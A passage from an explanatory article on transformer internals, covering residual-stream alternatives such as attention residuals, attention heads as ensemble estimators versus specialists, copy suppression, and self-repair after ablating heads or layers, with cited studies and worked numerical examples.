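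Csordás and colleagues found that models did not use their later layers more on harder competition mathematics problems or on questions that require chaining several facts. They should have done so if depth let them compose a solution from steps. The study also compared two separately trained Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights, by predicting the vectors in the larger model from those in the smaller one. The best matches came from layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers, which is consistent with the shrinking updates that Liu and colleagues measured.

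These results come from small sets of prompts and do not rule out transformers using depth for composition. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, the models used more of their layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. The training objective also mattered. On one test with longer problems than those in training, MoEUT solved 36% when trained to predict both questions and answers, and 63% when trained to predict only the answers. A standard transformer improved from 41% to 48% with the same change. Questions are largely unpredictable, and modelling them may take up layers that could otherwise work on the solution.

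### Replacing the fixed sum

The residual stream gives every layer's output the same weight. As more layers add to the stream, it grows and each layer's share of it shrinks, a problem that *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls dilution. If the updates are equally large and point in unrelated directions, the stream's length grows as the square root of their number, so after 100 updates each one is only a tenth as long as the stream. Dilution is harmless in an average of many similar estimators, where no single estimate has to stand out, but it is a handicap if a later layer depends on something specific that one early layer computed.

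Attention residuals replace the sum with a weighted average that each layer takes for itself:

input to layer l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

Here v₀ is the starting vector and the other v's are the outputs of the earlier layers, with attention and MLP layers counted separately. The weights α are positive and sum to one. They depend on the v's and on a vector that the layer learns in training, so they can change from token to token. A layer can take most of its input from one earlier layer and almost none from another, but because the weights are positive, the average cannot subtract an error that two earlier layers share.

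Hyper-connections, the parallel streams that DeepSeek-V4 uses, are another alternative with learned weights. The model can mix the streams only by taking weighted averages. *xHC* (2026) explains that without this constraint, repeated mixing can amplify a signal or make it fade over many layers, which destabilizes training.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs in language models with 18 billion and 28 billion weights, only a fraction of which are active for each token. It also tests a design of its own, which makes four versions of each earlier output by blending in different amounts of the preceding text, takes a separate weighted average for each version, and combines the four results.

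| How layers combine earlier outputs | Training loss (18B) | Average score on 12 benchmarks (18B) | Average score (28B) | Compute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 1.799 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 1.00 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 1.776 | 41.7 | 47.4 | 1.30 |
| Attention residuals | 1.769 | 41.8 | 49.4 | 1.35 |
| Multi-stream attention residuals | 1.750 | 45.7 | 52.4 | 1.58 |

The compute advantage, averaged over four model sizes, is how many times as much computation a model with the fixed sum needs to reach the same loss. The drop in loss from 1.799 to 1.769 means the model's typical probability for the correct token rises by about 3%. Raschka, in an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*, describes the gains in the original paper as consistent but modest, with an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in use. These gains have been enough for developers to adopt the designs.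 Qin and colleagues report that two models with around a trillion weights use them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with constrained hyper-connections and Kimi K3 with attention residuals.

Other teams are still looking for better rules. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary sum but adds a second store, from which each layer can retrieve a reconstruction of earlier outputs. Models with 400 million and 1.5 billion weights predicted text better with this addition than with the fixed sum, hyper-connections or attention residuals. *cmHC* (2026) discusses evidence that constrained hyper-connections may learn to mix their parallel streams too little, which would waste some of the capacity the extra streams provide.

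The success of learned weights is evidence that the layers are not interchangeable estimators, since equal weights would be the best choice if they were. This evidence is not conclusive, because the new designs also change how the gradient travels through the network, and part of the gain may come from easier training.

Smaller experiments by Qin and colleagues, on a model with 10 billion weights, help to locate the differences between layers. The fixed sum had a loss of 1.898. Their own design had a loss of 1.843 when it could weight every earlier output separately. They then grouped neighbouring outputs into blocks, added them up within each block as usual, and learned weights only for the block totals:

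| Outputs added together in each block | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.843 | 1.845 | 1.847 | 1.852 |

With eight outputs per block, the model weighted only four blocks but kept 84% of the improvement over the fixed sum. Simply adding the outputs of neighbouring layers therefore loses little of the improvement, most of which comes from weighting distant parts of the network differently. We would expect this result if the layers formed groups, with similar layers in each group and a different function for each group.

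The improvement also depended on the four versions of each output being different. When Qin and colleagues replaced them with four identical copies, each still with its own learned weights, the loss rose from 1.847 to 1.862, close to the 1.867 of ordinary attention residuals. Replacing the learned combination of the four results with a simple average raised the loss only to 1.851. Going from two versions to four lowered the loss by 0.003, and going from four to eight lowered it by another 0.001.

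## Attention heads as similar estimators or as specialists

The heads in one attention layer work in parallel on the same text, and the layer adds up their results, so they resemble Galton's crowd more than a stack of layers does. One theory treats the heads as estimators of a single quantity, with errors that partly cancel. But many of the heads that researchers have examined in trained models are specialists. They contribute different information about the answer, and some lower the scores of answers that other heads have raised.

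### What one head computes

A head has three trained matrices, which turn the stream's vector at each position into three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update the current position, the head takes that position's query, q, and computes its dot product with the key kᵢ of every position i up to and including the current one. A larger dot product means a better match. The head then converts the matches into weights:

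wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the head's result, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, is a weighted average of the values. If three words have scores (q·k/√d) of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With values of 10, 4 and 1, the result is about 7.7.

An attention head computes a weighted average, as does the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which statisticians have used since 1964 to make predictions from noisy data. The estimator averages known examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the new case. To predict the price of a house, it would average the prices of other houses, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. In an attention head, the values correspond to the prices, and the match between query and key measures the similarity.

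### Heads as estimators of one quantity

Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, extends this comparison from one head to a whole layer. Every head is an estimator of the same quantity, and the layer's output is a weighted average of their estimates. The weights αₕ are positive and sum to one. The expected squared error of the layer is then:

(Σ αₕBₕ)² + Σ αₕ²Vₕ + Σ αₕαₖCₕₖ

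Bₕ is the bias of head h, Vₕ is its variance, and Cₕₖ is the covariance between heads h and k. The last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different heads. With equal weights, this is the bias-variance-covariance decomposition that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996. Because of the covariance terms, averaging helps little when the heads' errors are strongly correlated.

Fokoué then looks for something in a model's weights that would reveal how correlated the heads are. The proposed measure, the Head Diversity Index, compares the matrices W that produce the heads' keys. For each pair of heads, it computes Gₕₖ = WₕᵀWₖ/d, and then:

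HDI = 1 − average of ‖Gₕₖ‖² over all pairs of heads

The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. Fokoué intends the index to run from 0, when all the heads have identical key matrices, to 1, when every pair reads orthogonal subspaces. Orthogonal here means that the directions in the stream that one head's keys depend on are at right angles to those of the other. The main theorem sets a limit on the error of a layer with H equally weighted heads:

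error ≤ squared bias + variance/H + c(1 − 1/H)(1 − HDI)

The number c does not depend on the index. If all the heads read orthogonal subspaces, the last term disappears and averaging divides the variance by H, as it would for independent estimators. Fokoué concludes that orthogonal heads are optimal and presents this as the reason heads in trained models specialize. The stream is usually just wide enough for all the heads to be orthogonal, because the standard design sets the size of each head to the width of the stream divided by the number of heads. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 12 heads of 64 entries and a stream of 768.

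The index needs a different scale to work as intended. If each key matrix had 64 columns of length one, all at right angles to one another, identical heads would score 1 − 1/64, or about 0.98, instead of 0. Averaging the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces would give the intended range.

### Problems with the theory's assumptions

A real attention layer combines its heads' results with a trained matrix instead of averaging them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) calls this matrix the output projection. Its entries can be negative and need not sum to one. The matrix can enlarge a head's result, reverse its sign or send it to a part of the stream that no other head in the layer writes to. In that last case, the stream holds the head's result separately from the others.

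The theorem also concerns an upper limit on the error, and lowering that limit need not lower the error itself. Its proof minimizes only the covariance term, as if the heads' bias and variance stayed the same whatever their keys read. But a head is useful only if its keys depend on relevant information. If the information needed to find the right word lies along a few directions in the stream, a single head may be able to read all of them. Forcing the other heads to be orthogonal to it would then leave them with no relevant information to read, which might make their errors less correlated but would also make them larger.

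Noise in the text can also make the heads' errors correlated. Suppose two heads average the values of the same four words, and each value has independent noise with variance σ². One head gives the values weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. Each head's error has variance 0.52σ², and the covariance between them is 0.16σ², so the correlation is 0.31 even though the heads focus on different words. In a longer text, averaging any number of heads with this correlation would reduce the variance at most as much as averaging about three independent heads. If both heads put nearly all their weight on the same word, the correlation is close to 1.

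Fokoué's proof sets the covariance between heads to zero when their keys are orthogonal. But attention weights are always positive, so heads that average the same values share some noise whatever the angle between their keys. Real heads have separate value matrices and can take different features from the same word, which may reduce this shared noise. Separate matrices do not help when the word itself is wrong, as in a prompt that contains a false statement.

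Fokoué reports no experiments and lists as open questions whether training leads to orthogonal keys and whether the index predicts a trained model's performance. Even if the index predicted performance well, that would not show whether heads estimate the same thing, since heads with different functions would probably also read different parts of the stream.

### Heads that a model can lose

If heads were noisy copies of one another, a model could lose many of them with little loss in performance. Two 2019 studies, one by Michel, Levy and Neubig and the other by Voita and colleagues, popularized this idea. As Kadem and Zheng recount, Michel's team removed each of BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) adds that one head per layer was often enough. It also describes early evidence of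 specialists, such as heads for grammar or rare words, alongside many dispensable unspecialized heads.

Removing heads one at a time can miss duplicates. If two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect, but removing both may badly hurt the model's performance. Not every removable head is a duplicate, though. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that put most of their weight on a marker at the beginning of the text, and these can be removed because they do little. A head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant.

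A head may also look redundant only because the test doesn't need it. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. Perplexity, which is one over the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token, improved by 0.92 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This comparison favors the smaller model, because Chowdhury used the same collection to choose the heads. But the smaller model also reproduced 91.5% fewer of the passages that GPT-2 XL was known to have memorized, so at least some of the 729 heads did something that the remaining heads did not take over.

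The choice of heads also matters, so they are not interchangeable. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) removed 20% of the heads in the smallest GPT-2 model and measured perplexity on mathematical word problems. Perplexity rose from 28.4 to 33.4 when the removed heads were those that scored lowest on a measure of importance, and to about 38 when they were chosen at random. The typical probability of the correct token fell by 15% and 25%, respectively.

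### Similar heads and interacting heads

Other studies measure the overlap between heads directly. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, examined a design in which each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

head's result = (A₁ − λA₂)V

A₁ and A₂ are the two sets of weights, V holds the values, and λ is a trained number. The two sets were similar for most words and differed more for the words with the highest weights. The subtraction therefore mainly removed the attention that both sets gave to unimportant words, much as subtracting one group of neurons from another can remove their shared noise.

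Kong and colleagues found that heads in the differential model had less similar attention patterns and outputs than those in a standard transformer. Giving a standard transformer fewer, wider heads did not have this effect. The differential model also reached a lower training loss, but the smaller overlap between heads may not be the reason, because its training was also more stable. It lost that stability advantage when λ was fixed. Heads with similar outputs also don't necessarily make similar errors, since two accurate heads should often agree.

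Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026) define interaction and duplication separately in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*. Two heads interact strongly if their output matrices write to similar directions in the stream and training pushes them in similar directions. The interaction score is the product of these two cosine similarities, so it is zero if either is zero. Duplication is the amount of information the heads' outputs share given the input. Two heads could therefore interact without being copies, for instance by adding different evidence for the same answer.

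In their experiments, however, Chakrabarti and Balachundar measure interaction as a stand-in for duplication, which is much harder to compute. Their definition of duplication also works only if the heads' outputs are partly random. In an ordinary transformer, the input fully determines every head's output, so no uncertainty remains for the heads to share, and the measure of duplication would be zero.

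To test whether penalizing overlap during training improves a model, they also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with two extra penalties. Its scores on six tests of false or unsupported answers rose by 8% on average, while its scores on tests of knowledge hardly changed. Interaction between heads increased within some clusters and stayed about the same between clusters. This contrast is partly due to how the team chose the clusters, which they identified from the final interactions. Still, the scores improved without every pair of heads becoming more independent.

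*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses a different method that separately measures redundant information, which either of two heads provides alone, and synergistic information, which only the pair provides. For example, whether two light switches are in the same position is synergistic information, because seeing only one switch is not enough to tell. In Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers and the most redundant ones were nearer the first and last layers.

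*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarizes this work and adds that the pattern is absent before training. Removing synergistic heads also harmed performance on complex tasks much more than removing redundant ones did. The method only ranks heads against one another, so it does not show how redundant a typical head is. It also analyses the heads' activity rather than their mistakes, so it cannot show whether redundant heads correct each other's errors.

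### Adding clues about the Colosseum

The clearest evidence for specialists comes from simple questions of fact. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found that some heads favour words connected with the Colosseum and others favour the names of countries, and that these heads belong to a larger division of labour. They applied direct logit attribution to 106 prompts about topics such as countries, capital cities and sports, and also split each head's contribution by the words it came from.

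Subject heads support the right answer mainly by using the subject, such as "The Colosseum", while relation heads mainly use the relation, such as "is in the country of". A head counted as either type only if its main source contributed more than ten times as much as the other. Mixed heads use both sources, and the MLP layers act somewhat like relation heads. Excluding components that lowered the right answer's logit, subject heads contributed 18% of that logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%.

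Subject heads contribute facts about the subject whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Some raise the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt is about Jordan's country. Relation heads raise the scores of much the same countries whatever the landmark. Both effects are visible in the model's final ranking for the Colosseum, where "Italy" comes first, followed by "Albania", which is the wrong country, and "Rome", which is not a country.

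Some invented logits show how two such groups can combine. For simplicity, the model has only four words to choose from:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits from relation heads | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of logits | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability from subject heads alone | 26% | 71% | 1% | 1% |
| Probability from relation heads alone | 26% | 1% | 71% | 1% |
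| Probability from the sum | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Average of the two probabilities | 26% | 36% | 36% | 1% |

Each group alone favours a wrong answer, but the sum favours Italy. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, and exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b), so adding two sets of logits is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each word and rescaling the products to sum to one. Italy's product is 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07, while Rome's is 0.71 × 0.013, or about 0.009.

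Because the sum multiplies the two groups' probabilities, a word needs reasonable support from both, and a very low probability from either one nearly rules it out. Averaging the probabilities would let a word do well with strong support from only one group, and in this example Rome and Spain would both beat Italy.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the same principle with a program that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds a point if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds a point if it is divisible by 3. The program then subtracts 1.5 points from the total, so only multiples of 6 score above zero.

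Multiplying probabilities correctly combines clues that are independent given the answer, provided each answer's prior probability is counted only once. If both groups of heads favour Italy partly because it is a common word, adding their contributions counts its commonness twice.

### How specialized the real heads are

The real heads are less neatly divided than those in the table. When Chughtai and colleagues tested what individual subject heads extract from "The Colosseum" alone, three of them ranked "Italy" first, so a single head can sometimes identify the right country on its own. For the Eiffel Tower, however, one of the three ranked "Paris" above "France", just as the subject heads in the table rank Rome above Italy. The most important relation head for the Eiffel Tower prompt ranked "territory" first, "England" fifth and "France" eleventh.

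The team also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits. For prompts about a landmark's country, the results were:

| Contribution removed | Loss | Typical probability of the right country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 60% |
| MLP layers | 1.57 | 21% |
| Subject heads | 1.79 | 17% |
| Mixed heads | 2.42 | 9% |
| Relation heads | 4.13 | 1.6% |

Removing different groups of components raised the loss by very different amounts, and the ranking of the groups changed with the question. For prompts about an athlete's sport, removing the subject heads raised the loss by 17%, while removing the MLP layers raised it by 483%. If the groups had been equally strong copies, removing any one of them would have raised the loss by the same amount.

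These results come from a small set of handwritten prompts, and the team kept only those for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. The results show how the model reaches correct answers, but not how often its components fail together. Heads also seem to be less strictly specialised in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, some relation heads favoured the right sport for a given athlete because earlier heads had copied information about the athlete to the words of the relation. When the team blocked this copying in a test of one such head, the head no longer favoured the right sport.

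### Why these heads would make a poor jury

The easier version of Condorcet's competence condition requires only that a voter choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Relation heads can fail even this. A head that ranks Spain first for every landmark is right only about landmarks in Spain. If the two groups in the invented example each cast one vote, Rome and Spain would get one each and Italy would get none.

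Addition can still find the right answer because it uses the scores of all the answers, not just each group's top one. Italy is a close second in both groups, while the top answer in each group gets no boost from the other. Combining also works for the neurons in the arithmetic network, which are individually right only one time in 23, but there it works because many neurons carry the same signal with different errors, whereas the subject and relation heads carry different information.

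Adding more specialists of one kind can make the result worse, because the sum depends on the balance between kinds. If the model contained k identical copies of the subject heads and one set of relation heads, the score would be 3k + 3 for Italy and 4k for Rome. Italy wins with one or two copies, the two tie with three, and Rome wins with four or more. By contrast, adding competent, independent voters to a jury only improves it.

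Averaging may still help within a group. The three subject heads that put Italy first extract information about countries, but they do not always make the same mistakes. For Michael Jordan, one raised "Jordan" and "Nile", as if the name referred to the country, while another raised "USA". If such errors are often independent, several subject heads together could give a more reliable clue than one, and the relation heads could then narrow it down. Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how often the errors are independent. Their definition of an additive mechanism requires qualitatively different components, to exclude identical ones that only make the model more confident.

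### Heads that lower an answer's score

Some heads contribute mainly by lowering the scores of words that earlier parts of the model predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because words in a text often recur. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

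This is also the head's main function on ordinary text. For 85% of the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to one, that one is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and, with weaker effects, in Pythia models.

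L10H7 also reduces the model's overconfidence, which most other heads increase. McDougall and colleagues point out that this may be a side effect, and that the head may have developed simply because early layers copy too much. Either way, a head can improve a model's predictions even if it usually lowers the score of the right answer.

Suppressing copied words corrects overconfidence when a model gives them too much probability, but otherwise removes useful signal. Suppose a model gives a copied word a probability of 90%, the word is right only 70% of the time, and there is one alternative. Subtracting 1.35 from the copied word's logit reduces its probability to 70%. This makes the right answer less likely in 70% of cases, but the average loss falls from 0.76 to 0.61 because the alternative gets a probability of 30% instead of 10% when it is right. Accuracy doesn't change because the copied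 word is still the most likely answer. If the copied word is right 95% of the time instead, the same subtraction raises the average loss from 0.22 to 0.40.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested both cases by changing how strongly L10H7 and a similar head attend to an earlier word. Their prompts began with a falsehood, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They used 10,000 prompts that GPT-2 could answer correctly without the falsehood:

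| Attention multiplied by | 0 | 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers out of 10,000 | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

At their normal strength, the heads did little to stop the model from repeating the falsehood. Making them five or ten times as strong restored the true answer about half the time, and changing random heads in the same layers had no such effect. At 100 times normal strength, the heads disrupted the model so much that it rarely gave either answer.

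Campregher and colleagues then replaced the falsehood with the true statement. Strengthening the heads now made GPT-2 less accurate. With their attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, although it only had to repeat it. The heads were suppressing copying in general, whether or not the copied word was true.

Even the successes depended partly on copying. In 62% of the prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer. With attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 answered 71% of these correctly, compared with 23% of the others. Lowering the score of one copied word often just let the model copy a better one.

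Whether suppression helps on a given task therefore depends on what the other heads have promoted. A standard test uses unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". McDougall and colleagues note that in GPT-2 Small, other heads copy the right name to the output and L10H7 lowers its score, but not by enough to change the model's answer. In Pythia models, the main suppressing head lowers the score of the repeated name, "John", which is the wrong answer.

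*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed that head through training. Early on, Pythia-160M usually chose the repeated name and was right only 32% of the time, even as its predictions of ordinary text were improving. The same thing happened in nine other training runs, which averaged 28% at their lowest points. A group of heads was copying the repeated name, while the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with their average outputs on other prompts raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.80.

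Dahiya and Blondin next transplanted the suppressing head's weights from the fully trained model into the early one. This change alone raised accuracy from 32% to 69%, and the same transplant raised it to 89% and 81% in two larger Pythia models. The suppressing head helped by subtracting the error that the copying heads shared. Adding more copying heads would have made the early models worse, because those heads all favoured the same wrong name.

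## What happens when a component is removed

Removing one of n equal parts from a sum or average removes 1/n of its signal. If 100 components each contribute 0.05 to a logit of 5, removing one lowers the logit to 4.95, because the other 99 contribute the same amount as before. In a transformer, removing a component also changes the input to later components, so their contributions can change too, which can offset the loss or add to it. For example, when a copying head stops promoting a name, the heads that suppress copied names have less to suppress, so the name's score falls by less than the copying head used to add.

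An ablation removes or replaces a component's output. It tests only whether the model can still produce its usual output, which may be wrong, so passing the test does not show that the components' errors cancel. Nine copies of the same voter would reach the same decision after losing one, but they would all make the same errors.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport, they used direct logit attribution to measure each layer's contribution to the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the top answer's logit fell.

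For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct contribution suggested, even though the ablation also deprived later layers of input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

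Late MLP layers also responded. Some of them normally lower the score of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, the MLP layers provided nearly all the compensation.

### Self-repair of single heads

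Whole layers are large pieces to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the collection that its developers had trained it on. They defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

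Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output with output from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads, in Pythia-1B and in models of other sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and more than offset the loss from removing the head on another, raising the correct token's score.

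Part of the effect comes from the rescaling before the unembedding, not from any head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the rescaling divides by a smaller number. If the correct token's logit is 10 and the missing head contributed 0.5, the other components still contribute 9.5. If the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%, the logit is 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

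When an attention head was removed, a few neurons in the last MLP layer also made up for a large share of its lost contribution. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Such neurons had often been lowering the correct token's score, and they lowered it less once the head was removed. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

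### Backups and counterweights

When one component is removed, another could compensate either because it switches on in response or because it was already opposing the removed component's signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested which explanation fits in four models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the scores for "true" and "false".

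Ahmad and colleagues weakened this signal in steps, until it was neutral and then until it favoured the opposite verdict. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas an emergency backup would do little until the signal was nearly gone. Of those 68, 52 contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened, and the team calls them counterweights. Counterweights already oppose the signal in the intact model, and an ablation only lifts that opposition. The proportions may differ for other tasks or components, because the team studied one task and picked components whose output weights strongly affect words about truth and falsehood.

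The best-known backups are in GPT-2 Small, which completes the sentence about Mary and John using three heads that copy "Mary" to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups along with the three main heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual ablations added together.

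These backups were already contributing before the damage. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads that take part in this task and found that seven responded in proportion to the weakened signal, each counteracting the change.

Compensation also depends on what the missing part computed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage, the eight backups did not stand out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports the same in an image model, where disturbances of equal size that lacked the same relation to the block's computation did not produce the compensation. Some functions may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components that four models used to represent whether something is alive, searched again with the same method, and found no compact replacement.

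### How ablations mislead

Three invented networks, each with two components, A and B, and a total logit of 4, show what removing a component can fail to reveal. In the first, A and B each add 2. In the second, A adds 4, and B adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 4. In the third, A adds 10, and B subtracts 60% of what A adds.

| | Plain sum | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of A and B | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 | 10 and −6 |
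| Logit of the intact network | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logit without A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Logit without B | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Logit without either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the backup network, removing either component A or component B alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Direct attribution finds A but gives B a score of zero, the same score as a component that does nothing.

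Self-repair does not always protect the answer. In the counterweight network, A contributes 10 logits, but removing it lowers the output by only 4, so the self-repair is 6 by Rushing and Nanda's definition. The network has still lost its entire signal. A large measured repair can mean that the intact network was cancelling much of its own output.

Two components can hide each other's effects even if neither responds to the other. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the example of a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are each 0 or 1. When both are 1, the result is 1, and it changes only if both are set to 0. None of the three automatic search methods in the paper identified both inputs.

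Restoring a missing signal can reveal components that removal misses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes starting from a run in which two signals are missing and restoring one at a time. If either signal is enough to produce the output, restoring either one brings the output back, so both components show an effect. But if the output requires both signals, restoring just one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal and restoration each miss one of these arrangements, so researchers need both tests.

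Testing every combination of heads is impractical because GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues start instead from a set of heads already known to matter. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the known set present and once without it, and look for heads whose effect grows. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

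Single ablations are still useful. Rushing and Nanda point out that components differ enormously in importance and that repair is usually incomplete, so the most important ones tend to stand out. Errors are more likely for borderline components and on narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

### Why training would produce self-repair

Language models do not lose attention heads in ordinary use, so the ability to compensate for a missing one seems to waste weights. An early explanation was that dropout during training prepares models for such losses, but DeepMind trained the model in the Hydra study without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate.

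Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation for part of the effect, in which many components improve a running estimate of the answer. If an early head does a job, it may also leave a sign in the residual stream that the job is done, and later heads capable of the same job then contribute less. When they tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium and added it to that head's input, the head's contribution shrank, as this explanation predicts. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small also copy names in other kinds of text, so they have uses besides backup. However, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear self-repair for some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, which suggests that models do not handle every job this way.

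Self-repair can also grow during training that includes no deliberate damage. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained a model further on sentences like the one about Mary and John. One head's self-repair increased steadily at first and later changed abruptly.

Suppression, which can already help the intact model, offers a simpler reason, because compensation follows automatically when the prediction it opposes gets weaker. Models with less suppression should then repair less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found this pattern in six Pythia models on the same name task. They ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured the drop in the right name's lead. In a second test, they prevented selected backup heads and the suppressing heads from changing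 their outputs:

| Model size (weights) | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Drop in the lead | −0.07 | −0.23 | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Drop with responses blocked | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.77 | 0.91 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the lead ended up slightly larger than before the removal. In the largest, the lead fell by about two thirds of the removed contribution. Heads that suppress the lead had reduced it by the equivalent of 25% of its final value in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so weakening that suppression could restore much less of the lead in the largest model.

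Blocking the responses made the damage worse at every model size, so the larger models still had heads that helped. Less suppression is therefore not the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in these models, but they have not tested this.

The trend matters for compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing their weights less precisely. When Gupta and colleagues compressed the retrieval heads instead of removing them, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. Compression that is harmless in a small model may therefore harm a large one. All these measurements come from one simple task, so other abilities may behave differently.

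### Single points of failure

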